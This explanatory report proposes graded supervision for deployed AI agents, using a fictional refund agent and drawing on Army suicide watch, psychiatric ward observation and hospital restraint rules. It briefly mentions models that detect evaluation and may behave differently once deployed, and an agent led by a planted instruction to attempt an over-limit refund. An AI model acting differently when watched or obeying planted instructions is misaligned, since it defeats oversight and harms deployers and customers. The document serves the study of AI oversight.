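# Graded supervision with time-limited reviews for high-risk AI systems in use

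## What is graded supervision, and why might a deployed AI system need it?

Graded supervision is a way of keeping a person, machine or software system in service after someone has found that they may cause harm. The people in charge assign the person or system one of several levels of monitoring, limit what they may do, and set a date by which their case must be reviewed. The US Army does something similar with unit watch, in which a unit observes one of its soldiers when there is a risk of self-harm or violence. Hospitals watch some patients more closely than others, and armed forces keep flawed weapons and software in use under restrictions. The same arrangement could apply to AI systems already in use, particularly agents, which are programs that let a language model act through software tools.

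Such a regime has five parts:

- **Trigger:** the event or evidence that leads to elevated-risk status, a formal finding, made after deployment, that a particular system needs closer supervision than it had.
- **Tier:** the level of supervision that the system then goes on.
- **Operating restrictions:** limits on what the system may do, for whom, how often or with which tools, while it stays in use.
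- **Review interval:** the longest time allowed before someone must decide again whether the status and the restrictions are right.
- **Named authority:** the identified person or office entitled to set, change or end the status.

An invented case shows them together. An online retailer runs a customer-service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds. The retailer is the deployer, and the company that developed and sells the agent is the provider. One Monday the retailer's finance team finds that the agent paid 38 refunds the week before for goods that customers had not returned. The retailer's policy treats more than ten wrong refunds in a week as a trigger and names the head of payments as the authority for this agent. She moves it to the second of three tiers, where a clerk checks a fifth of its refunds every day. Until further notice, the agent needs a clerk's approval for any refund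 above $40 and loses the tool that issues store credit. It still answers questions about deliveries. The head of payments must review these measures within 14 days, or sooner if the provider ships a new model, which counts as an event trigger. At the review she can step the agent down to a looser tier, keep it where it is, or step it up. If the likely losses exceed the amount she may approve, she must escalate the decision to the finance director within one working day.

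The parts depend on one another. Without a named authority, the finance team has a list of wrong refunds but nobody who can limit the agent. Without a review interval, the $40 cap may stay in place for years after the fault is gone, or staff may quietly stop applying it. *Risk Tiers*, by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), defines risk tiers as categories, based on expected harm, that fix mitigations and responses in advance. The retailer wrote down the content of each tier beforehand, so the head of payments does not have to bargain with the sales department during an incident over what closer supervision means.

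The status applies to the agent as this retailer runs it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating and authorizing AI systems, calls this the configured system, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. The wrong refunds might come from an outdated returns policy in the retailer's own files. If so, another shop that uses the same model has nothing to correct, and restricting the model everywhere would not fix the policy.

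### Two meanings of "high risk"

European law classifies an AI system as "high-risk" based on what its provider intends it for. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can qualify under the EU AI Act. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, for which product rules require an outside conformity assessment before sale. The second is to be intended for use in one of eight sensitive areas, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second route has exceptions, such as for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk. High-risk systems carry duties from the start, regardless of their record in use.

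The other meaning is a judgment about one system, based on what people learned after its launch. The AI Act also allows for such judgments. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* summary, national authorities evaluate a system that appears to present a risk. They can require corrective action if they find that it breaks the rules, and can restrict or prohibit it if the operator does not do enough.

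A system can be high-risk in one sense but not the other. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk in the first sense from the day it goes on sale, even if it never makes a serious mistake. The retailer's refund agent is outside all eight areas, but after the 38 wrong refunds it needs closer supervision than it had. "Elevated-risk status" refers only to the second sense.

### Why one approval at launch is not enough

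Part of the reason is that a system can pass a test and still have rare faults. If a fault occurs independently in each request with probability *p*, the chance that *n* test requests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a clean test, at the usual 95% confidence. Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 clean trials to put the rate below 10%, 299 to put it below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. If the retailer's agent pays one wrong refund per 1,000 requests, a test of 299 requests will still come back clean about 74% of the time. At 5,000 requests a day, that agent makes about five wrong payments daily. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the test requests resemble the ones customers will send.

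*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed, and more testing of the same kind would not solve this problem.

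Other faults arise only when parts are combined. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, a refund agent reads a document containing a planted instruction and attempts a refund above its limit. Its reply to the customer may still look correct, so a test that scored only replies could pass the agent. A system can also cause harm while doing exactly what its owner intended, if the refund policy itself treats some customers badly, and a search for malfunctions will not find that harm.

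An AI system can also change after it is approved, so the approval may no longer describe the system in use a few months later. Providers release new model versions, deployers edit prompts and add tools, the data shift, and users change their behavior as they get used to the system. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' releases and check new features before they went live.

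Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence list the components it depends on, so that a change affects only the evidence that relies on the changed part. In the refund example, all four pieces of evidence remain valid after a small edit to the system prompt. A major model change invalidates the evidence that a check on the server stops excessive refunds, while other items need only a review or a new test. This would save a lot of work, but it depends on someone listing the dependencies correctly. Srivastava leaves open how to treat many small edits that add up.

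### What NIST found about monitoring after launch

If approval at launch is not enough, someone has to monitor the system in use. The report by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, surveys how far that is possible. Its authors worked at NIST, most of them in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. (These figures add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of more than 250.) They also reviewed 87 papers, with a cutoff of June 2025. Nobody recorded the workshops, so two reviewers worked from notes to sort the statements by theme.

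The result is six categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the retailer's agent.

| Category | What it measures | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refunds that follow the returns policy |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Failed calls to the payment system |
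| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of outputs | Whether clerks read a refund before approving it |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Planted instructions in customers' messages |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether refunds respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Whether some groups of customers lose out |

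Of the six, human factors made up a larger share of what people raised in the workshops than of the literature, and the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the human side.

They separate gaps, which are areas that have received too little attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles. One gap is the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants were often unsure what to measure, and some did not know what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. Another gap concerns baselines and the thresholds beyond which a deviation should prompt a review or a correction. A trigger needs such a threshold. The retailer can easily write its limit of ten wrong refunds a week into a policy, but it couldn't use the survey to judge whether ten is a sensible number.

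The lack of ground truth, meaning reliable records of what the right output would have been, is a barrier. Correct labels for live cases often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. Refunds are a fairly easy case, because warehouse records eventually show whether the goods came back. There may never be such a clear record for an agent that gives medical or legal advice, so its deployer could miss a trigger for months without being negligent.

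Information sharing is another gap. Providers learn how customers use their models only if deployers monitor that use and report back, and deployers cannot see inside the models they buy. Participants did not know where to report bad model behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and companies have little incentive to disclose incidents. If the refund agent's fault lies in the provider's model, other retailers may each have to discover it themselves.

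Several of the open questions that Rao and colleagues list concern parts of graded supervision, including whether monitoring should depend on risk, how often it should happen, and whether dates or events should trigger it. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The survey is good evidence that experienced people lacked answers in the spring of 2025, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails or whether tiers and deadlines would improve it.

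### Review dates and expiry dates

A review date obliges someone to look at a decision again, but the system keeps running if nobody does. With an expiry date, the system has to stop unless someone renews its permission to operate.

British regulation has examples of both. In a statement on new rules for business, Prisk (2011), then a business minister, told Parliament that ministers would have to review each regulation within five years. If a regulation also had a sunset clause, ministers might need to renew it to keep it in force. A duty to review does not by itself make a regulation expire, and departments have missed their deadlines. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which tracks these reviews, reported in *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) that 47 were overdue in May 2026. The number had fallen from more than 80 in April 2025 to 47 by December, but then stopped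 falling, partly because departments also missed new deadlines. The law required these reviews, and the committee had written to the most senior officials about them. A company's internal policy on its chatbot is unlikely to create more pressure to review on time.

Permission to run US government computer systems works the other way. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal health insurance agency, an authorization usually lasts three years, but a major change or a security breach requires a new one sooner, according to its guidance. The agency's chief information officer must sign each authorization personally. Under general guidance from NIST (2021), the authorizing official likewise may not delegate the decision, and a system's owner may not be its authorizing official.

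DSS's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2018), a set of answers for defense contractors from the US Defense Security Service, shows what expiry means in practice. Once an authorization ended, the contractor had to stop processing on that system. Contractors were to apply for renewal 90 days ahead. If they had done so and the agency was too busy to decide, it could grant a short extension, but extensions were not automatic. So under a strict expiry date, an operator can be forced to stop using a system because the reviewer has a backlog, and a reviewer under that pressure may renew without looking closely. Some organizations drop the end date, and NIST allows them to set a frequency of authorization instead when a system is under ongoing authorization.

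Expiry here means that the system's permission to act lapses unless a review renews it. If the retailer's agent loses its permission to pay refunds after 30 days because nobody reviewed it, every refund goes to a clerk. If the restrictions on the agent lapsed instead, a missed review would let it pay any refund. Letting permission lapse is the safer default when a wrong action would do more harm than an interruption, but it is a poor default when people depend on the service from hour to hour.

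Srivastava assigns each piece of evidence a review-by date and, optionally, a later hard expiry date. No authorization may outlast the evidence it depends on. Each authorization also needs a named authorizer and its own expiry date, after which it is no longer valid.

### How much of this exists for AI

Parts of graded supervision already exist separately. Federal computer security has expiry dates, event triggers and named officials, but these were designed around security and privacy, not what an agent decides to do. European law has a procedure for individual systems that present a risk. AIGI (2025), reporting on an expert meeting, recommends that organizations assign AI systems to risk tiers at defined points throughout their lifecycle, though it describes existing approaches as divergent and sometimes incompatible. US bank supervisors have long expected banks to validate and monitor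 their models, but when they revised that guidance in April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI, as Srivastava notes.

As of December 2026, the full regime for AI is still a proposal. Srivastava's proposed method comes close, combining monitoring tiers, restrictions, dates and a named authorizer in one record. Its only worked case is the fictional refund agent, and the public software does not yet implement the tiers. Srivastava lists seven untested hypotheses about whether the method works, including one about whether teams could keep such records at an acceptable cost.

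## How does the US Army supervise a soldier judged to be at risk?

The Army can put a soldier on unit watch if the soldier has thoughts of suicide or of killing someone else but the risk does not seem high enough for a hospital. The soldier's unit observes the soldier and limits access to weapons, alcohol and sometimes particular people. Unit watch has most of the parts of graded supervision, and Army clinicians have used it both at home bases and in war zones. *Suicide and Homicide Risk Management*, a textbook chapter by the Army physicians Payne, Hill and Johnson, sets out levels, forms and deadlines for the practice. The chapter grew out of a 2008 article and is advice rather than regulation. Units already used watches routinely, but the three physicians knew of no Army publication that gave reasons or guidelines for them.

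They argue mainly that a psychiatric ward can be the wrong place for a soldier at low or moderate risk. Admission takes soldiers away from their work and friends, and the stigma may follow them back to the unit. Military psychiatry has long favored brief treatment close to the unit, with the expectation that the soldier will return to duty. The authors also report having seen admission make symptoms worse, but offer this only as an anecdote.

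They have a second, more contentious reason. Some soldiers threaten suicide in order to leave the Army or avoid a deployment, which the chapter calls "military-specific" ideation. If such a soldier has few other risk factors, Payne and colleagues recommend a watch, which offers some protection without letting the soldier leave or avoid deployment, and keeps hospital beds free for others. This requires a clinician to judge the soldier's motives, and a mistake could be fatal. Payne and colleagues warn that the lack of a psychiatric diagnosis is weak reassurance, because only 26% of the soldiers who died by suicide in 2005 had one.

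### The four levels

At a home base, which the Army calls a garrison, the chapter has four levels of supervision.

| Level | Observation | Restrictions | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duty | Ordinary attention from leaders | None | No deadline |
| Buddy watch | Constant from the first formation of the day until lights out; the soldier does not sleep alone in a room | No working weapon, no alcohol, medication one dose at a time, no combat duty | Within 5 days |
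| 24-hour watch | Constant, including at meals and at night | As for a buddy watch; the commander must also clear visitors from outside the unit, except family | Within 24 hours |
| Psychiatric ward | By hospital staff, who have observation levels of their own | The soldier leaves the unit | Up to the hospital |

On either watch, the unit also searches the soldier's room for dangerous items. When a soldier has threatened someone, the clinician may recommend that the commander warn that person, move the soldier to another section and order the two to avoid each other.

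Supervision can be loosened or tightened. A buddy watch is one way to step down from a 24-hour watch or a hospital stay. A soldier whose risk has not fallen after at most five days on a watch, despite treatment, should go to hospital. The limit exists partly because constant observation, the strictest supervision a unit can provide, takes other soldiers away from their jobs, so the unit cannot keep it up for long.

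The chapter's deadline for a buddy watch is five days in its information paper for commanders but five working days in its sample procedures for clinics. A soldier who starts a buddy watch on a Friday would be due back by Wednesday under the first deadline and by the following Friday under the second.

Both watches leave much of the soldier's routine unchanged. The sample forms recommend regular noncombat work and physical training, which often improve symptoms. They also prohibit measures that would identify the soldier to large numbers of people in the unit, such as making the soldier wear a safety vest all day. According to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the armed forces, one unit in the United States had required soldiers at risk of suicide to wear reflective vests with signs that identified them as troubled. No Army regulation prohibited this at the time. Many soldiers on watch have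 told clinicians that peers and leaders ridiculed and harassed them, which could discourage others from admitting that they need help.

### The version for deployed units

Payne and colleagues remove the buddy watch from the options for deployed units because soldiers in a war zone have far more access to weapons and the watch leaves the nights largely uncovered. They replace it with a looser level called "basic precautions". The unit takes the bolt or firing pin out of the soldier's weapon and keeps the soldier on base and away from combat duties until further notice, but nobody has to observe the soldier. Payne used this level extensively during a deployment in 2006 and 2007, often for soldiers with vague suicidal thoughts and few other risk factors. The form has a space for the next appointment but sets no maximum interval.

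The next level is the 24-hour watch, or a short stay in a medical company's holding area if the base has one. The level above that is evacuation to a combat support hospital, for soldiers at high risk, those who have made a medically serious attempt, and those whose risk has not fallen after up to five days. Few evacuated soldiers return to duty. Because evacuation is so hard on the unit, a deployed clinician has more reason than one at home to keep a soldier at the level below.

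### Who recommends, who decides and who ends a watch

To start a watch, a clinician assesses the soldier and records why the risk does not call for a hospital stay. The clinician then writes a memorandum to the soldier's commander, giving the type of watch, its rules and the time of the next appointment. The soldier's escort, usually a noncommissioned officer, signs for the memorandum and takes it to the commander or first sergeant. This lets the clinician release the soldier from the clinic even when the commander can't be reached, but the plan depends on the escort until the memorandum is delivered.

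The clinician can only recommend a watch. The commander may ignore the advice but then takes on "significant responsibility for the outcome". That responsibility is mostly to the Army itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members and their families cannot sue the government over injuries or deaths that arise from military service. Courts have since dismissed suits that accused commanders of failing to act on direct evidence that a soldier was suicidal. The Army can still discipline commanders and physicians if an internal investigation finds fault.

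The soldiers who keep watch are the least prepared people in the arrangement. Payne and colleagues acknowledge that these soldiers may have little or no experience of a watch and may not realize how serious a lapse could be. If the at-risk soldier's condition worsens, the supervisor must call the clinic or, outside working hours, bring the soldier to an emergency room. This duty works as an event trigger, but it depends on untrained people noticing the change.

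Only a clinician may recommend ending a watch, and does so in a second signed memorandum. Under the sample forms, the clinician ends the watch "in agreement with" the commander, but the unit is not authorized to continue it once the clinician has recommended ending it, because the soldier may experience that as harassment. In practice, a commander can refuse to start a watch but has no authority to prolong one. This protects soldiers from a commander who might use a watch as punishment or prolong it out of excessive caution.

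### A review deadline without an expiry date

A watch has a deadline for review but does not expire on its own. Under the sample memoranda, it runs from the day of signing until someone ends it. If the soldier misses the appointment or the clinic has no time, the observation and restrictions stay in force.

That protects a soldier who may still be in danger, but the unit has to keep supplying observers, and a tired unit may watch the soldier less closely. The chapter's sample procedures have no step for a missed appointment and assign no one to act when a deadline passes.

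The chapter's case study shows how loosely clinicians may apply the review intervals. A 31-year-old soldier in a combat zone said he would kill himself unless he could go home to save his marriage. His clinician recommended a 24-hour watch. The soldier chose which colleagues would stay with him, kept his usual work schedule and came to the clinic every other day. The watch lasted about two weeks, and he later completed the deployment. The garrison procedures require a new evaluation within 24 hours, half the interval used here, and both versions of the model call for hospital if the risk has not fallen within five days. His risk may well have been falling, and the longer watch may have been good judgment, but the chapter presents this case as an illustration of its method.

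### The evidence from 2004 and 2005

Payne and colleagues admit that "essentially no research exists" that directly tests whether unit watch is safe or effective. Their data came from the Army Suicide Event Report, a form that covers suicides, attempts and other events such as hospital admission for suicidal thoughts. One item records whether the soldier was "under command observation" at the time, a category that includes unit watch.

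For 2004, the Army received reports on 54 of 70 suicides and on 259 other events. One soldier who died and one who attempted suicide were under command observation. For 2005, it received reports on 71 of 83 suicides, and none of those 71 soldiers was under observation. Of 723 reported events in the active-duty Army that year, two happened under observation. (The reports had marked five, but two of these involved only suicidal thoughts and one came from another branch of the military.)

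The paper concludes that the figures offer "some support" for the idea that watches are safe and may reduce suicidal behavior in the short term. The data hardly support even this modest conclusion, because nobody counted the soldiers on watch. A single death would be alarming among 100 watched soldiers but might be a success among 10,000.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a count of zero proves. Take an army of 500,000 soldiers with 83 suicides a year. Suppose that 200 soldiers are on watch on a typical day and that each has 20 times the average risk. If the watch has no effect at all, the expected number of deaths under watch is

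200 × 20 × 83 / 500,000 ≈ 0.66 per year.

At an average of 0.66 deaths a year under watch, about half of all years would have none. The result for 2005 could therefore have occurred whether or not the watch was effective.

Missing reports, 16 for 2004 and 12 for 2005, add to the uncertainty. If just one of the missing cases from 2004 involved a watch, the number of deaths under observation that year would double to two. The chapter gives the one known death as 1%, its share of all 70 suicides that year, but it is nearly 2% of the 54 with reports.

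There was no comparison group either. Clinicians send the soldiers they consider most at risk to hospital and put others on a watch, so the two groups would have different outcomes even if neither measure worked. The count also stops when the watch ends, so it omits a soldier who dies a week later. Payne and colleagues suggested comparing a post that often uses unit watch with one that rarely does, which would at least provide a control group.

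A later case report, *Case study illustrating risks of garrison unit watch for soldiers* (Brown and Sheridan, 2015), is much less favorable. It describes a suicidal soldier who went on a watch instead of into a hospital. Everyone involved had agreed on the plan, but within two days the watch had deteriorated to an unacceptable degree. Brown and Sheridan accept that watches are often necessary on deployment but argue that in a garrison the risks may outweigh the benefits. They say clinicians who recommend a watch must expect periods when the unit pays less attention. One case cannot show how often watches break down, but this one shows that a sound plan can fail even with everyone's consent. A study of deaths alone would miss such a failure if the soldier survived.

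The Army's wider prevention work had a similar gap. *Recommendations to Enhance Army Suicide Prevention* (2023), which the research organization CNA produced through a pilot project with the Army, called on the service to develop metrics and systematically evaluate its prevention strategies.

### Two deaths after a handover

Two soldiers died days or weeks after others recognized that they were in danger. In both cases, the weak points were the handover from one group of people to another and the follow-up.

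Sgt. Elder Fernandes, aged 23, admitted himself to the hospital at Fort Hood, Texas, in August 2020 because of suicidal thoughts. During his stay, his commanders met with him and his medical providers to develop a care plan. The hospital released him on August 17. According to the Fort Cavazos Media Center, the base's news service, medical providers had deemed him fit for duty, and his supervisor took him to the home where he asked to go. The supervisor left him standing outside the home, which belonged to a friend. *Family of Fort Hood sergeant questions Army's effort to find him* (Thayer, 2021) reports that police found the friend's wife was expecting him but never heard a knock.

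Stars and Stripes later described what happened next, drawing on the Army criminal investigators' file. On August 18, Fernandes missed the morning formation and a safety check with his unit's behavioral health team. The investigators first heard that he had checked in at 7:43 a.m., but learned when they followed up that he had not. Fort Hood's health officials said that clinic staff must try to reach a high-risk patient on the day of a missed appointment, and should contact the unit commander if they fail. Nobody did this for Fernandes. His supervisor and another sergeant called his phone and drove to the house, but the criminal investigators did not learn that he was missing until late on August 19, about 48 hours after he was last seen there.

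Those hours may have mattered, because police concluded that Fernandes was alive for up to three days after he disappeared, and a local man saw him on the afternoon of August 19. A railroad employee found his body on August 25. A spokesman for his division disputed that the unit had done little, saying finding him was the top priority from the first missed formation.

The case also raises doubts about judging a threat by its apparent motive. Fernandes told the hospital that he would kill himself if he had to stay in the Army, according to his family's lawyer. That resembles the statements that Payne and colleagues call military-specific. Thayer's reports do not mention a unit watch after Fernandes's release, so his death is not evidence that a watch failed.

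An independent committee reviewing Fort Hood at the time found that the base had no formal protocol for soldiers who failed to report for duty, and that leaders improvised during the critical first 24 hours. The Army then created an "absent-unknown" status, which gives the commander at most 48 hours to decide whether the soldier left voluntarily or is missing. According to Joint Base San Antonio, the status also prompts action by the unit and law enforcement. A missed contact now sets a deadline for a decision and makes a named person responsible for it, which the unit watch procedures did not do.

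Spc. Austin Valley, 21, survived a suicide attempt in Poland in March 2023, and his unit sent him back to Fort Riley, Kansas. He died by suicide 30 days after the attempt. Beynon (2023), in *A Soldier Attempted Suicide in Poland*, reconstructed his supervision from text messages, location records, an appointment schedule and interviews. Valley was not allowed to handle military firearms, but he had to check in only once a day, by texting "up" to a sergeant, who "liked" the message. His parents said he also received a four-day pass over Easter. He made frequent trips off base, and each of his appointments was with a different provider.

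A daily text is much less supervision than a buddy watch, under which someone would have been with Valley all day. It can show that a soldier is able to send a message, but it reveals little about how he is doing. Seeing a series of different clinicians also made it less likely that anyone would notice a change in him. Some important facts remain uncertain. His parents said he had no inpatient care after his return, while the Army declined to discuss his treatment, citing medical privacy. Beynon's account is careful journalism, not an official finding of fault.

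The Army did publish findings on another soldier, Sgt. 1st Class Robert Card, a reservist who carried out a mass shooting in Maine in 2023. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable on findings and recommendations from Sgt. 1st Class Robert Card*, a senior officer said that Card's leaders had repeatedly taken steps to address his deteriorating mental health but had also failed in several ways. The investigation found some officers derelict in their duties and identified procedural breakdowns in his medical care. Here too, the unit and the clinicians both knew of a problem and made mistakes in handling it.

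One proposed remedy is to make someone responsible for soldiers after a hospital stay. *SAFEGUARD* (2026) describes a set of programs that includes remote case management for soldiers whom a prediction model identifies as high-risk when they leave psychiatric care. A case manager might have noticed that Fernandes missed his safety check, but we can't tell from the program's design whether it reduces deaths.

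### Army policy since 2023

When Valley died, the Army had no uniform policy on how to monitor a soldier after a suicide attempt or for how long, according to Beynon's review of its policies. Existing rules did require that soldiers on a watch never be left alone, but whether that requirement applied depended on whether a commander called the arrangement a watch.

Within months, the Army issued its first regulation devoted only to suicide prevention. The U.S. Army's 76-page *Army Suicide Prevention Program* (2023), or AR 600-92, took effect on September 8, 2023. The U.S. Army's *Army Unveils New Suicide Prevention Resources to Bolster Program Implementation* (2023) describes the regulation's sections on prevention, crisis intervention and "postvention", meaning what commanders should do after a death or an attempt. The program's manager said the regulation puts more emphasis on prevention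 before a crisis.

In *After Years of Delays, Army Releases New Suicide Prevention Plan*, Beynon (2023) criticized the plan for concentrating on warning signs and risk factors without clearly explaining what a junior leader should do for a soldier in trouble. For example, commanders should consider on-base housing for some suicidal soldiers who own guns, but it is unclear when. Officials who knew how the Army wrote the policy attributed the vagueness to their fear that commanders would follow detailed rules too rigidly and overlook each soldier's particular circumstances, but they agreed that giving no guidance was also a risk.

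Their worry is reasonable, but it applies more to treatment than to handovers. Two suicidal soldiers may need very different care, but someone has to confirm that each one arrived, and someone has to act the same day if either misses an appointment. Fixed rules for these steps would barely limit a commander's judgment.

Current guidance for reservists keeps the division of roles that Payne and colleagues described. Under the U.S. Army Reserve's *Suicide Prevention*, the commander refers the soldier for an emergency mental health evaluation and then agrees or disagrees with the clinician's recommendation. Under a separate Army Reserve guide to evaluations that commanders order, the military clinic returns a completed form to the commander, and an escort is provided if anyone perceives a risk.

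Restrictions on private property are weaker than those on military equipment. A unit can disable an Army rifle, but for personal weapons, according to the Reserve's guidance, commanders may ask soldiers about access and request that they store the weapons voluntarily in the unit's arms room. Commanders can withdraw permission to keep a weapon on post, but they have little control over one kept at a soldier's home off post. The 24-hour watch partly avoids this problem by keeping the soldier under observation, but only until the watch ends.

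Expertise is also still short in places. *Suicide prevention efforts at Fort Hood lack 'professional expertise,' Army says* (Peck, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a contract request from the corps based there, which acknowledged that existing resources did not provide specialized professional expertise in suicide prevention. A system in which commanders depend on clinicians' recommendations works badly if too few people are qualified to make them.

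### Daily check-ins for every soldier

In November 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll ordered leaders to check in with every soldier, regardless of individual risk, because the holidays can be a high-risk period for self-harm. An officer or noncommissioned officer in every formation had to call, text or visit each soldier once a day through January 15, according to the American Legion's *Army secretary tells leaders to check in with all their soldiers* (2025).

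Unlike unit watch, the order had an end date, needed no trigger or clinician, and restricted nobody. It also reached soldiers whom nobody had identified as being at risk, which matters because so few of those who die have a diagnosis. But leaders had to divide their attention among everyone, and a daily message can easily become a formality, as Valley's did.

Driscoll based the order on the 11th Airborne Division in Alaska, where leaders had made checks on soldiers a priority and the division had gone 14 months without a reported suicide. That is encouraging, but the division previously had a high suicide rate, and a unit with an unusually bad period often improves afterward even if nothing changes. The Army as a whole had 289 suicides in 2023 and, according to preliminary data, 260 in 2024, so the number also varies without such an order. To separate the effect of the check-ins from ordinary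 variation, the Army would need to compare units that made them with similar units that did not, but the order covered every soldier at once and left no units for comparison.

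## How do hospitals match monitoring to risk, and does it work?

Hospitals use several forms of graded supervision, often with more detailed rules than the Army's for unit watch. Researchers have tested some of these hospital systems on hundreds of thousands of patients. Psychiatric wards assign patients levels of observation. US hospitals may restrain a violent patient only under an order that expires within hours. On general wards in the UK, nurses turn each patient's vital signs into a score, which determines how often they must check the patient and whom they must call.

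### Observation levels on psychiatric wards

British psychiatric wards have generally used three levels of observation. Under general observation, staff know roughly where the patient is and check in during the normal course of the day. Under intermittent observation, staff check on the patient at set intervals, such as every 15 minutes. Under constant observation, someone keeps the patient in sight at all times, or within arm's length if the risk is very high. Constant observation requires one staff member per patient around the clock and leaves the patient almost no privacy.

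According to *Interventions to reduce self-harm on in-patient wards*, a systematic review, staff almost always put patients at risk of self-harm under constant observation, and the risk of suicide is higher soon after admission and immediately after discharge. Staff know patients least just after admission, so the observation level they choose on the first day is more likely to need changing. After discharge, the ward's observation has ended, as it had for Sgt. Fernandes when he disappeared.

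The best-known British figures come from *In-patient suicide under observation* (2015), a report by the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH), a research program at the University of Manchester. The inquiry examined suicides by psychiatric inpatients who were under observation at the time, and asked patients and staff what they thought of the practice. Over seven years, an average of 18 such patients died each year in the UK, 91% of them under intermittent observation. The inquiry concluded that the approach then in use, especially intermittent observation, was not working safely enough.

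Far more patients may have been on intermittent observation than on constant observation, so the 91% figure does not show that intermittent observation is ten times as dangerous. As with the Army's figures on unit watch, a death rate cannot be calculated from the number of deaths alone. The inquiry's concern is still reasonable, because about 18 of these patients died each year even though staff had already recognized that they needed watching.

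Intermittent observation can also fail because patients are alone between checks. If a check takes 30 seconds and happens every 15 minutes, staff see the patient for about 3% of the time. A patient who notices the schedule can predict the next check. Staff can vary the intervals to make this harder, but that doesn't reduce the average time the patient spends alone.

The records of these checks can be misleading too. A sheet with a signature for every 15 minutes looks the same whether a nurse made each visit or filled in the whole column at the end of the shift. To detect false entries, the hospital has to compare the sheets with something the nurse doesn't write, such as door or camera records.

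*The prevalence of constant supportive observations in high, medium and low secure services* (Lambert, Chu and colleagues, 2018) examined a year of clinical records from one National Health Service (NHS) mental health trust. A small number of patients accounted for a disproportionate share of the observation hours. Patients had more adverse incidents while on constant observation than while off it. Staff start constant observation when a patient is doing badly and stop when the patient improves, so incidents would cluster in those periods even if the observation prevented many of them. A constant observer will also see and record incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed. For these reasons, the finding is not evidence that observation causes harm.

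Lambert and colleagues found that high, medium and low secure services differed widely in how much they used constant observation and why they started it. Some of that difference must reflect different patients. If some also reflects local habit, similar patients are getting different levels of supervision, and researchers could compare their outcomes. That may be the most practical way to test the levels of supervision, since no hospital would leave acutely suicidal patients unobserved for a trial.

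### Restraint orders that expire

Restraint can injure or kill the patient it is meant to protect, so a US federal regulation, 42 CFR 482.13(e), limits how long a hospital's permission to restrain a patient lasts. Hospitals must follow the regulation to take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs.

The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), as CMS was then called, adopted the time limits in 1999 from the private body that accredits hospitals, according to Relias Media's *HCFA mandates new limits for restraint, seclusion use*. A federal statement quoted in Relias Media's *HCFA overrules JCAHO restraint standard* referred to reports of deaths and injuries from the inappropriate use of restraint and seclusion.

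eCFR's *Condition of participation*, the government's online text of the regulation, defines restraint as anything that immobilizes a patient or makes it harder to move freely. It includes a drug that staff use to control behavior, if the drug is not standard treatment for the patient's condition. Seclusion means confining a patient alone in a room that the patient is physically prevented from leaving. Staff may use either one only to protect someone's immediate physical safety, and only after determining that less restrictive measures would not work. They may never use them as punishment or for their own convenience.

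A physician or another licensed practitioner responsible for the patient's care must order the restraint. If the attending physician did not give the order, staff must consult that physician as soon as possible. Nobody may write a standing or "as needed" order, so each use requires its own decision, and a hospital cannot approve restraint in advance for a patient whom staff expect to be difficult.

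For violent or self-destructive behavior, the maximum length of an order depends on the patient's age:

| Age | Longest single order | Orders needed to cover 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or older | 4 hours | 6 |
| 9 to 17 | 2 hours | 12 |
| Under 9 | 1 hour | 24 |

Suppose staff restrain a violent adult at 10 p.m. on a Monday. By 11 p.m., a physician, another licensed practitioner or a specially trained registered nurse must see the patient face to face. That person must evaluate the patient's situation, condition and reaction to the restraint, and whether the restraint should continue. The order expires at 2 a.m. unless a practitioner renews it, and renewals can continue until 10 p.m. on Tuesday. After that, a practitioner must see and assess the patient before writing a new order.

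These times are maximums. If the patient is calm by 10:40 p.m., staff must end the restraint then, even though the order has more than three hours left. The federal rule still requires the visit within the first hour, however short the restraint was, according to guidance from the State of Michigan (2020).

The weakest part of this schedule is the long gap between the first visit and the 24-hour assessment. Trained staff must monitor the patient throughout, at an interval set by the hospital, but the federal rule doesn't require a practitioner to see the patient before each renewal. Oregon expressly allows renewals by telephone or fax. A practitioner could thus extend the restraint five times based on reports from ward staff, who would have to deal with the patient if the restraint ended. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Time Limits* provides a late remedy. After each 24 hours of continuous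 restraint, a second physician, who has less reason to defend the original decision, must examine the patient and give an opinion.

The hourly limits also apply only when staff restrain a patient for violent or self-destructive behavior. For other restraints, such as those that stop a confused patient from pulling out a breathing tube, hospitals set their own rules for when the order must be renewed. Whether the four-hour limit applies therefore depends on how staff describe the patient's behavior.

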